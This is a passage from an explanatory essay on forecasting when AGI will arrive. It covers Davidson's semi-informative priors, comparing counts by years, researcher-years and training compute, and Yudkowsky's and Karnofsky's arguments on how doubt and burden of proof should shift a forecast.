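The second class is a check on the method. Davidson assumed that researchers in 2020 were trying to build ten transformative technologies, and he expected fewer than one to arrive every twenty years on average. If the formula gave each a high chance, it would predict far more technological revolutions than anyone expects.

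For the third, he assumed that history contains two developments on the scale of AGI and spread their probability over the years in proportion to technological progress. The result should be higher than the probability of AGI alone, because other developments could also transform society. The rate for conjectures comes from AI Impacts, which studied how long mathematicians took to settle them.

Davidson considers mathematical conjectures the least informative class, although they have the best data, because a conjecture is a single precise statement, whereas AGI may be more like a large collection of problems. He thinks the goals of research fields are the closest comparison, but fields vary widely in how often they succeed. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. His preferred range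 is 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and his best single estimate is 1 in 300.

Yudkowsky requires the cases behind a base rate to be "sufficiently similar". He was rejecting Moravec's brain estimate as a base rate for AGI, but the same test is hard for any of these classes to pass. Someone could also compare AGI to perpetual-motion machines, which inventors pursued for centuries and never built. Davidson limits his first class to feasible technologies because experts think AGI is possible in principle. That is a good reason to exclude perpetual motion, but it comes from knowledge about AI and physics, not from the statistics used to calculate a base rate.

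A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* proposed counting people instead of years. If the number of people interested in AGI's date grows exponentially until AGI arrives, about half of everyone who ever wonders about it will live within one doubling time of its arrival. A randomly chosen member of this group should therefore expect AGI within about one doubling, which puts the median five years away if the number doubles every five years. But the argument would also have given five years in 1970, so it gives no information about when the growth will end.

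### Years, researchers or computation

Davidson also varied the starting date. Starting in 2000 instead of 1956, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, removes 44 years without AGI from the count. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100, this raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 12%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers it to 0.2%. But technology advanced very slowly for most of that time. If each year is weighted by technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 is equivalent to only about 139 modern years, and the probability is 5%.

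Counting each calendar year as one trial also gives a year with a few dozen AI researchers the same weight as a year with many thousands. Davidson's alternative was to count each 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI as one trial. He estimated from the number of published papers that this total was growing about 11% a year, whereas American research as a whole had grown about 4.3% a year. AI research therefore gets about two and a half times as many trials a year as a typical field. With his central first-year chance of 1 in 300, this change raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

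He then counted each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. Here it is easier to work in orders of magnitude. Let D be the growth since the starting point without AGI, k the growth still to come in the period, and A the growth at which AGI originally had even odds of having arrived. To a close approximation,

P(AGI in the period) = k/(A + D + k).

One of Davidson's versions starts at 10²¹ FLOP, about what a brain performs in two weeks, assuming developers would have to run an AGI for at least that long to debug it. It also assumes a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run reaches 10⁴¹ FLOP, Cotra's estimate for evolution, so A is 20. Davidson did not literally believe either assumption, but he thought both were useful guides. GPT-3 had covered about 2.5 orders of magnitude by 2020. Davidson expected another 3.3 by 2036 if the largest run then cost $100 million,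 or 6.3 if it cost $100 billion. This gives a probability of AGI by 2036 of 3.3/25.8 to 6.3/28.8, or 13% to 22%.

GPT-4.5 had reached about 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025, so D is 5. If the largest training run grows by another four orders of magnitude by 2036, the probability of AGI in that period is 4/(20 + 5 + 4), or 14%. Counting years instead of compute, with a first-year chance of 1 in 300, gave 2.6%.

Two things explain most of this difference. Ten years adds little to the 70 since 1956, while four orders of magnitude is a large addition to the five since 10²¹ FLOP. The calculation also relies on the evolution anchor, which is itself in doubt. Davidson's other method starts in 1956 and ties the computation required to his 1-in-300 estimate. It gave 7% to 13% by 2036, still well above the 4% he got by counting years.

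### Eight percent by 2036

The table shows Davidson's 2021 estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

To combine them, he gave each way of counting a weight of 30% and gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI cannot be built. He then adjusted the weights because AGI had not been built by 2020. For example, if first-year chances of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 start with equal weight, 64 years without AGI shift the weights to 39% and 61%, because that outcome is more likely under the lower chance. The combined probability of AGI was 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%).

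Davidson deliberately ignored what AI systems could do. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only a yearly report on the number of researchers, the amount of computation and whether AGI existed. Such a person would have given AGI too high a chance in the early 2020s, because they could not see how far the systems of 2020 were from it. Davidson therefore redid the calculation assuming that AGI had not arrived by 2025, which lowered the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

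That year has now passed without AGI by his definition. But his central estimate assumed that the most expensive training run of 2036 would cost $1 billion, and GPT-4.5 had already cost about $400 million in 2025. Faster growth in spending would raise the 4.6%.

Either figure is a starting point, which a forecaster should update on the evidence that the isolated person never saw. If the progress since 2020 is ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, a prior of 4.6% rises to about 33%. If the progress is only twice as likely, the prior rises to about 9%. The forecast for 2036 depends more on how strong the forecaster judges this evidence to be than on most of the choices in Davidson's framework.

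### Whether doubt should make the date later

Some people argue that forecasters who expect AGI soon should predict a later date simply because they might be wrong. Yudkowsky gives this argument to Humbali, a character in his dialogue who constantly appeals to humility and base rates. He adds that Open Philanthropy does not argue this way.

Humbali argues from entropy, a measure of how widely a probability distribution is spread. A forecaster who gives AGI an equal chance in each of the next 20 years has a median 10 years away and an entropy of log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. Spreading the same probability over 60 years raises the entropy to 5.9 bits and moves the median to 30 years away. Humbali concludes that a less confident forecaster should have more entropy, and therefore a later date.

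Yudkowsky answers with a forecast whose median is 50,000 years away. Someone might reach it by noting that humans have existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI and guessing that it will take about as long again. This forecast has far more entropy than Humbali's, so by Humbali's argument it should be even humbler. But it also implies about a 98% or 99% chance that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years, which Humbali admits would be overconfident.

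Davidson also criticizes the reasoning behind such a forecast. Expecting something to last about as long again as it already has is a form of Laplace's rule. Someone using it would expect a month-old building to stand for one more month, because the rule ignores what people know about buildings.

Entropy also depends on how the forecaster divides up time. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI will arrive between 1 and 1,000 years from now and knows nothing else. Giving every year the same probability puts the median about 500 years away, with a chance of about 1% in the first ten years. Giving every tenfold range the same probability, so that 1 to 10 years is as likely as 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000, puts the median about 32 years away, with a one in three chance in the first ten. Both are reasonable ways to express ignorance, so the forecaster cannot use ignorance alone to decide which median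 to move toward.

Doubt moves a forecast toward what the forecaster would believe without their own argument. Suppose someone gives AGI a 50% chance by 2036 but thinks there is a 20% chance that their reasoning is worthless, and would then fall back on a prior of 5%. Their overall probability is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5%, or 41%, so their median moves past 2036. For someone who starts at 1%, the same doubt and prior raise the probability to nearly 2%. Humbali is therefore often right that doubt should move the forecast later for people who expect AGI very soon, but only because most plausible fallbacks are later than their own dates.

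Forecasters have a better reason to change their date when they know what kind of mistake they are likely to make. One reader of Yudkowsky's dialogue suggested that forecasters who fear they have missed a possibility should ask what the missing possibilities have in common. An overlooked route to AGI can only make the date earlier, while an overlooked obstacle makes it later. Yudkowsky moves his dates slightly later because, in his experience, events take longer than he first guesses.

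In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky (2021) asks how good a forecasting method has to be before people should take it seriously. He accepts that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but argues that transformative AI within a few decades is less extraordinary than it seems. In his own forecast for 2060, he makes a modest allowance for the burden of proof, cutting the odds by between a third and a half.

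This differs from Humbali's argument because it concerns a particular kind of claim. If dramatic predictions usually turn out false, a forecaster has some reason to discount the next one. How much depends on what counts as the default. Davidson's prior is already a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, before considering what AI systems can do, whereas many people start from the feeling that AGI is nowhere near.

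If we ignore the difference between AGI and transformative AI, moving from 20% to Karnofsky's two-thirds by 2100 means raising the odds from 1:4 to 2:1. That takes evidence eight times as likely if such AI will arrive this century as if it won't. Someone who starts from 1% would need a ratio of about 200 to reach two-thirds.
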